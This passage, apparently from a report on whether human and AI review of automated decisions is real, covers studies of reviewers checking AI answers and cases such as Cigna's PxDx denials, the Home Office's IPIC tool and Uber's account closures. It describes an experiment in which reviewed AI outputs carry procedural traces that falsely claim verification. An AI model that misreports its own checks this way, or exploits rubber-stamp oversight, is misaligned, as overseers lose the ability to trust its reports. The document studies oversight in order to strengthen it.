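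The negative values arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, which appears mostly as a rise in c. Links made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising d′ by 0.3 to 0.5, but those who had links and no explanation still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

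The links were a form of passive transparency, and the researchers recorded every click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had not. Opening a source was voluntary, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on each question.

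Most people ignored the links, but the links still affected how sure they felt. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale. For wrong answers, it rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Some participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. A log could reassure R.K. in the same way, by making every label look checkable.

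Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer "yes" to whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

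Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people directly whether an explanation contained an error. They gave each of 800 participants one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and the reasoning behind it. They had edited some of the reasoning so that it left out a key step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
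|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Self-contradictory | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |

These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps. The justification in row 4,217 leaves out whose rent went unpaid, and people found this kind of fault the hardest to see. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models.

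The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because of the question they were asked. They learned from it that an error was possible, and they had to give an answer about the reasoning. Each person also judged only one case, so nobody had time to get bored. R.K. would probably notice less with only an approval button beside each justification.

Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40 per cent. It hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their stated trust in the system, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. The 40 per cent estimate combines responses to sound and faulty reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less likely to object to anything, rather than worse at recognising faults.

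Longer explanations can also be hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose mistakes in models' step-by-step reasoning described it as too long, repetitive and poorly structured. Some lost the thread when a model corrected itself or returned to an earlier point. Participants also wanted an outside source to check the reasoning against.

### Telling analysts how a system searches

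Information about a system's limits may help people more than an argument for its answer. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, studied ten intelligence analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. The analysts had to identify the probable owner of a mobile phone linked to the sale of an illegal gun. They questioned a system called Pan, which searched a database and drew the links it found between people, phones and companies. Five of the analysts could also read a description of each search's purpose and limits.

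One analyst assumed that if Pan found no path between two people, none existed. After learning from the description that Pan searched only three links away, the analyst changed the next questions. Another analyst, who did not have that information, misunderstood what the search had covered and so treated a connection as a red herring.

The five analysts with the descriptions reached a conclusion faster. They showed more understanding of the system, fewer misunderstandings and fewer pauses longer than three minutes, and all three differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case.

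The study was small, with five people in each group, and the researchers measured understanding by classifying what the analysts said aloud. The analysts worked by video call and asked a researcher to operate Pan for them. More importantly for R.K., the researchers planted no errors, and the evidence in the scenario could not prove any one answer, so the study can't show whether transparency helps people reject a wrong result. It does show that experts can use information about what a system left out. In the hardship study, an equivalent would be a note that the software had discarded every passage shorter than ten words.

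### When errors are rare

Experimenters often make half their cases faulty to collect enough data, whereas only 4 per cent of the hardship labels are wrong. Researchers who study airport security and cancer screening have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In some experiments, making targets rarer while changing nothing else raised the share missed from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent.

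*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and this criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from a distraction, did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

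A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rare errors. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the criterion that leaves the fewest wrong labels in the hardship data is

c = ln(24) / d′

where 24 is the number of correct labels for each wrong one. If R.K.'s d′ is 1.5, the best c is 2.1. R.K. would then catch about 34 of the 400 errors, spoil about 20 correct labels and leave 386 wrong, which is hardly worth the effort. With a d′ of 4, R.K. could reduce the total to about 70. Telling R.K. to be more suspicious would make the first result worse. R.K. needs better evidence about each row.

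The calculation gives equal weight to missing an error and changing a correct label to a wrong one. But approving a dangerous command could destroy a company's database, while refusing a safe one wastes a minute. A sensible reviewer would accept refusing many safe commands to avoid approving a dangerous one, so the rarity of dangerous commands does not excuse the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

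Rarity may affect coding differently from visual search. Caruso and colleagues found a larger rise in the criterion when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and R.K. receives no such feedback. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items without feedback and, when one category became rare, began to include borderline cases they had left out before. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong label might therefore start to reject debatable but correct ones.

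*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) did find the usual pattern among people labelling images. They missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10 per cent of images contained one. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of mistake, but could make matters worse when the categories were most unbalanced.

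Majority voting fails in that situation because most reviewers are wrong. If three independent reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors, a majority vote misses about 65 per cent. The hardship team could not assume adding two more people like R.K. would make the review safer. The team would do better to act when any one of the three objects, although that would produce more false alarms.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people disengage from the task more often when there is little to find. That explanation is closer to the complacency psychologists described in control rooms than to a deliberate change of standard. The cause matters to the hardship team because breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but would not help one who is paying attention and expects every label to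 be correct.

Seeded errors can make people more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each response, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They also searched slightly longer before deciding a display had no T, and false alarms remained rare.

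Further experiments showed that the students improved because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, they got better mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers had added more often. If the hardship team seeded only mistakes about relatives, R.K. might get better at catching those but not at noticing indirect remarks about skipped meals.

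Airport security already uses this approach. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. Managers use the results to decide who needs more training. Such a system both measures people's performance and keeps them alert, which complicates the measurement. Once screeners or reviewers expect planted errors, their detection rate no longer shows how they would perform if nothing were planted. A team would have to seed few errors to learn how well R.K. normally reviews, but more to keep R.K. alert.

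### AI reviewers and longer traces

Some organisations use one AI model to review another's work. Chen and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether AI reviewers are affected by a procedural trace, a written account of the steps the reviewed model claims to have taken. A trace looks like part of an audit trail, but the traces in this study came from templates and did not record any real process.

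In each of 19 tasks, an assistant had to recommend a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. It recommended either a suitable restaurant or one that failed a single requirement. Five AI models then had to accept or reject the recommendation. They also saw short customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed the failure if there was one. The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of every requirement, or a walkthrough with an added claim that one requirement had been double-checked. For unsuitable restaurants, this claim was about the failed requirement, so it was false.

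The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgements. The table combines results for the five models in the condition where the customer reviews did not identify the restaurant.

| Trace | Errors rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

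The longer traces led the models to reject more good recommendations, but not to accept bad ones. The change was almost entirely in the models' criterion. A false claim of verification did not change how many errors they caught.

In about 60 per cent of the wrongful rejections in this condition, the reason given was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but longer traces still increased them in three of the five models. With names added, one of those three, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 25 per cent of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 65 per cent with the longest trace. Two Claude models were much less affected by the traces.

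These results cannot be applied to people. Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and the experiments on people suggest that they may react in the opposite way, since explanations made Theta's users accept more answers. A model can process every word of a long trace, while a person may skip it or lose track of the reasoning. The models also judged each case separately, so they could not become tired or careless after 50 approvals. Even among the models, the effect varied so much that one model's result did not predict another's.

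The near-perfect detection also depended on the task setup. The models were told to check claims against the evidence, half the recommendations were wrong, and the decisive review was always in view. When Lijo allowed an AI reviewer to look up only one figure in each financial brief, the reviewer caught about a third of the seeded errors.

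## Review records from systems in use

In deployed systems, reviewers approve decisions that can deprive someone of money or liberty. An unusually detailed set of approval records comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States.

### Denials at Cigna

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than a language model. It uses a list of tests and treatments that shows which illnesses Cigna will pay to have each one used for. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

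*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) draws on internal company documents to report that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

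Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that PxDx existed to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarise their case, Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not give another figure. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

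The two sides disagree partly about what a doctor should compare. If the doctor only needs to check whether the list allows a certain test for a certain illness, the software has already done so, and a doctor who looks at the same codes and list can add little. A doctor who reads the patient's file might find a good reason for the test that is not in the codes.

This happened to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test because of persistent bone pain. The result confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

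One reversed denial doesn't show how many others were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to deny, and it may have had that right in most cases. Appeals could not show how many denials were wrong either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5 per cent of those patients appealed. Even if Cigna reversed all 1,500 of those denials, its error rate would appear to be 0.5 per cent instead of 10.

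Checking claims took doctors' time and also cost the company money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens before a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests PxDx covers typically cost about as much, and Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many of these claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna would have saved nothing if each denial had needed a review costing more than that.

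The company had to decide to add the nerve test to the list, and one careful medical review at that point could have affected all 17,800 claims. In the presentation that ProPublica describes, the company acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience". But scrutinising the list can only catch bad rules, so it cannot identify a patient whose circumstances don't fit a generally sensible rule.

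### What approval time can show

An average approval time limits how many cases anyone could have scrutinised, even if some received much more attention than others:

share of cases scrutinised ≤ average time per case / shortest time a real check takes

If a real check of a claim takes at least a minute, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means that Cigna's doctors could have scrutinised at most 2 per cent of the denials (6,000 of 300,000), even if they spent no time on the rest. If a check takes only ten seconds, the limit rises to 12 per cent. The limit therefore depends on what counts as a check, which the two sides dispute, and on whether the average is accurate. If the true average were 12 seconds, doctors could have spent a minute on up to 20 per cent of the claims.

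The hardship team could apply the same test to R.K. Suppose the pipeline produced its first label at 14:00 on 3 March. R.K. approved the run at 16:05, which left at most 125 minutes to check rows. At a minute each, R.K. could have compared at most 125 of the 10,000 labels with their segments. A colleague could work this out from the log without interviewing R.K. or knowing which labels were wrong.

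A long approval time proves much less. R.K. could open the approval screen, go to lunch and approve the file afterwards. Short times can also mislead if the software records only the last step of a review. A doctor who had already read a file on another system might need only a second to sign. Total working time is more reliable evidence, because nobody can check 60,000 files in a month on any system.

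The value of review times as evidence also depends on how managers use them. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, so managers had enough information to ask whether anyone was reading the claims. But a scorecard of cases cleared makes a doctor who signs without reading look productive. If managers instead rewarded longer reviews, doctors could leave files open on their screens, which would make the times less useful as evidence.

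### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used PxDx. Drozd held that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

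The ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. As Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim. For that purpose, Drozd assumed that the alleged 1.2 seconds was true. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

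Cigna's own records helped its defence in part of the case. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a particular kind of letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their claims and dismissed their challenges to its use. They had alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose when it used PxDx, but Cigna held most of the records that could have been used to check this.

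According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had given the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the lawyers had begun to question its staff under oath. The next major decision is whether the two remaining plaintiffs may represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. The parties agreed, subject to the judge's approval, that the plaintiffs would file their argument by 29 October 2026, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. On that timetable, a ruling is unlikely before spring 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027, when the court could examine how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

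### Accepting and rejecting in the Home Office's IPIC tool

Outsiders know roughly how fast Cigna's doctors are said to have worked, but little about what was on their screens. They know more about what staff see in a tool used by the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, but little about how fast those staff work. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends what immigration staff should consider doing next, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. Staff must respond to each recommendation, so IPIC is an example of active transparency.

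The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) has pictures of the screens. A caseworker first sees a list of recommended tasks, with details such as each person's gender and nationality. Tabs above the list count the tasks that are recommended, accepted, rejected and on hold. When the caseworker opens a task, they see further details, including the person's name, reference number and date of birth, and a menu with options to accept the task, reject it or place it on hold.

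Rejecting a recommendation takes caseworkers more work than accepting one. The campaign group Privacy International studied the training materials and reported this difference in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint it filed with the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) on 18 August 2025. Caseworkers must enter an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They must also make sure that the tool doesn't pick up a rejected case again for the same recommendation. The complaint argues that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that in some cases the tool may in effect be making the decision alone.

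Under the cost model, this difference would have little effect on whether R.K. looked at a segment. If R.K. had to spend two minutes explaining every rejected label, checking a row would be worthwhile once a missed error would take up about 33 minutes of R.K.'s time, compared with 31 minutes if no explanation were needed. The requirement would matter more after R.K. had looked and was still unsure, because accepting the label would be the quicker way to finish.

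Written reasons for rejections are still useful because they can help the department find a faulty rule and are some evidence that the caseworker looked at the case. An acceptance without a reason provides no such evidence. Asking for reasons for acceptances too would remove the imbalance, but busy staff might paste the same sentence into every box.

Accepting may also involve more work than the screen suggests. The Home Office says an accepted recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system, but Privacy International says accepting a recommendation results in the action. If staff do have to enter the action, and that takes longer than explaining a rejection, rejecting could be quicker overall. Someone would have to time both from start to finish to find out which is easier.

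The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled an earlier dispute over access to the training materials, records the Home Office's position. The department said it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It said IPIC helped staff decide which case to deal with next and did not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. It also said it checked a random sample of data from its features or rules every year.

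In a November 2024 notice ruling on a freedom-of-information request, the ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. That notice does not decide the data protection complaint that Privacy International filed nine months later. In March 2026, the group's case page, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), listed the complaint and its supporting documents but no ICO ruling.

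Caseworkers who are free to reject recommendations may still accept them all, whether because the recommendations are good or because there is no time to check them. IPIC records the response to each recommendation and the date of any change, and managers can produce reports covering up to six months of activity. The Home Office could use these records to publish rejection rates. If its annual checks also established how many recommendations were inappropriate, it could compare that number with how many were rejected.

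The department could also test the alleged nudge directly. It could require a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, leave the process unchanged for the rest, and give both groups some recommendations already known to be wrong. If the caseworkers who had to explain every response caught more of these errors without rejecting more good recommendations, Privacy International's concern would be well founded. If the two groups did equally well, the lack of an explanation for acceptances would matter less.

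### What an override rate can show

Researchers have obtained override rates for some other public-sector tools. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

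Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the remaining 5 per cent does not show how often they thought a level was too high.

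Low override rates like these can mean that staff merely approve what the computer recommends, as critics often argue, or that the tool is nearly always right. The table compares two imaginary tools that are each used on 10,000 cases and have the same override rate as the Polish one.

| | Accurate tool, careful staff | Poor tool, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that staff correct | 40 | 50 |
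| Correct outputs that staff change to wrong ones | 18 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Wrong outputs after review | 28 | 1,958 |

Someone who saw only the override rate could not tell these offices apart. The 97 per cent approval rate for coding agents' permission requests has the same limitation.

Once someone knows the tool's error rate, the override rate becomes much more informative. Staff cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so

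share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

If an independent check had found that 5 per cent of the Polish profiles were wrong, staff could have corrected at most about 12 per cent of the errors (0.58 / 5). If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they might have corrected every one. These figures are upper limits because some of the changes may have been mistakes.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. An office that changed 30 per cent of profiles might have a poor tool and attentive staff, or a good tool that staff distrusted. The rate can also miss corrections that people make before the tool produces a result. A job-centre counsellor who expected an unsuitable profile could enter a borderline answer differently, and the log would then show an accepted profile with no override.

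The error rate is often hard to establish. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high and nobody attacks her again, the rating may have been wrong, or police protection may have prevented an attack. To study how people respond to mistaken risk scores, researchers need some other way to know which scores were wrong.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that gives each report of possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. The hotline's call workers consider the score along with other information when they decide whether to recommend an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. Researchers could later calculate what the scores should have been.

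*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions on cases with correct and incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It also found that workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the workers weren't simply ignoring it.

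The fault worked somewhat like a set of seeded errors, except that no experimenter planted them and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. The study is therefore stronger evidence about real review than an override rate alone. It also counts against the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because the workers told good scores from bad ones to some extent, although the need for extra approval made some overrides harder.

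One plausible explanation is that the call workers had other evidence. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history in county records. A score that conflicted with both would have seemed odd even to someone who knew nothing about how the tool worked. According to the former Cigna employees, medical directors saw no patient records, so they had nothing comparable to question a denial with. In the hardship study, R.K. would be more like the call workers if R.K. had conducted the interviews and remembered the sister.

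The Allegheny study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the score the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score could also misjudge a child's risk, and the study does not show how well workers would notice that kind of mistake. The wrong scores may also have been easier to notice because the fault made them clash unusually clearly with the facts of a case. Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they still followed some.

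### Records that outsiders can read

Cigna's records contained enough information to raise doubts about its reviews, but there is no sign that they made the doctors examine more claims. The company sent figures from these records to the medical directors every month as a measure of speed. Journalists used similar figures to question whether the doctors could have read what they signed.

A patient could not have done this with a denial letter alone. Van Terheyden's letter carried a medical director's signature, and it would have carried the same signature if the doctor had spent an hour on his file. Van Terheyden suspected that the doctor had taken little care, but he couldn't know that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Likewise, R.K.'s single click can be seen only by looking at all 10,000 rows together.

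Access to the full set of records is therefore crucial, but outsiders can't easily get it. ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees, and the patients' lawyers obtained their 2.1 million pages through a lawsuit. Privacy International asked the Home Office for IPIC's training materials in October 2023 and received redacted copies a year later, after complaining to the ICO. Those guides describe the actions available to caseworkers in the tool but don't include the log of how they used it.

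Outsiders can question an official account on the basis of a single document. The Home Office used a related tool to help staff decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The department told Privacy International that it had stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool saved work. But the group later received a Home Office letter from May 2024 that referred to an automated recommendation in one person's case, and it argues that this contradicts the department's account.

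Deleting information can make such investigations harder. According to Privacy International's reading of the Home Office's data protection assessment, IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. An investigator might then find that a caseworker had accepted a recommendation to prepare someone's removal, but would have to check other systems to work out what the caseworker could have known at the time.

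## What law and auditing standards accept as proof of review

Courts, regulators and auditors often have to judge whether someone really reviewed a decision long after the event, from little more than a signature or a log. Few would accept R.K.'s initials as proof, but they differ in what other evidence they expect.

### Human involvement and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include explicit consent. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by adding a human to the process, and the easiest way to do that is to have someone click to approve each decision without reviewing it.

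European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance revised in 2018. They wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Suppose the labels in the hardship study determined who received a payment. R.K. could have changed any of them, but a single click after a glance at kappa would fail this test because R.K. never considered the segments.

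The Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed a more elaborate procedure in April 2023, after Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to analyse other facts besides the software's findings. According to the law firm De Clercq, both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and a lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention".

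The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case in support of the drivers, quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close an account permanently. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

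The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

The court held that Uber had failed to show what the two employees did with the other drivers' files. It did not find that they had ignored them. Notes of what each employee examined and a count of how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged would have helped. The interview was better evidence than the protocols because it took place in this case, while the decision could still change, though an interviewer can also ask questions without considering the answers.

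Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard. If two employees each independently recognise half of the innocent drivers who are flagged, at least one of them will object in 75 per cent of those drivers' cases. If neither opens the file, the second signature adds no protection. The existence of the rule doesn't show whether either employee opened the file.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. It held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A court therefore has to consider how far the score determined the outcome, even if a person signed the refusal.

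An organisation that proves human involvement may not have to explain its system. The Amsterdam court held that people have a right to information about a system's logic only if the decision was solely automated, and it rejected the request of the driver whom Uber had interviewed. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly. On the Amsterdam reading, a driver who suspects that a review was nominal may have to prove it without the information about the system that the proof may require.

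UK law now creates a similar incentive. Since a 2025 reform, it has allowed many solely automated decisions by default, with safeguards that include a right to contest them and obtain human intervention. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that these safeguards cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and reports criticism that organisations may add token involvement to avoid them. The government can define what counts as meaningful.

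In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over other account closures. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its policies include human review and that it will appeal. Given the 2023 ruling, Uber will probably need evidence of what its staff did as well as what its policies required.

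### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers logs and human oversight in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits. The Act does not list coding research interviews as a high-risk use, but a public authority that used the hardship labels to award payments would probably have to comply.

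| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

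A system can satisfy Article 12 and still make oversight impossible. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The recruiters make the final decision. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter sees only the top 20, with no way to open the other applications. The log may contain all 500 scores, each with a time and a model version. But the recruiter cannot correct a mistake that kept one of the other 480 applicants off the list, so the final human decision does not protect those applicants.

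Punzi and colleagues also point out that many providers build their systems on another company's model. If that company doesn't share enough technical information, the provider may be unable to demonstrate compliance, and the deployer may struggle to oversee the system.

Compliance with all three articles would not guarantee scrutiny either. The provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to assign suitable people, but for most systems the articles don't specify how many outputs those people must examine, so a trained official with a working override button could approve 10,000 benefit decisions without reading them.

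The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. The log must identify those two people, like the approver column in the hardship study. It must also keep the input that produced the match, so an investigator could repeat the comparison, but it need not show how carefully the two people checked the match.

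Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on motivation and on how the deployer organises the work. The provider could add a warning to R.K.'s screen, for example, but that would not change the Friday deadline.

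The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would often need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that an organisation could meet its AI Act duties on awareness and staffing but still have made a decision that counts as solely automated under the GDPR.

The minimum period for keeping logs is short compared with the time a dispute can take. In the Cigna case, lawyers were still gathering evidence in 2026 about a system the company used to deny claims in 2022. Deployers may have to keep logs longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it.

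These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including those for recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to write technical standards. The law will presume that a provider who follows these standards complies, so they could in practice determine what evidence of oversight a provider needs. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

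### How auditors test a manager's review

Financial auditors have more experience of checking whether a signature reflects a real review. Large companies listed in the United States need an outside auditor's opinion on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Many of these controls are management review controls, in which a manager looks over a figure and investigates if it seems wrong. For example, a finance director might compare each quarter's sales with the forecast and sign the report, so the auditor would have four signatures a year to assess.

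The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, warned in its Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 of October 2013 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors should find out what information the reviewer used, what the reviewer expected to see, how large a difference would prompt an investigation, and how the reviewer resolved any differences. The reviewer's competence and authority also matter, as does the accuracy of any report the reviewer relied on.

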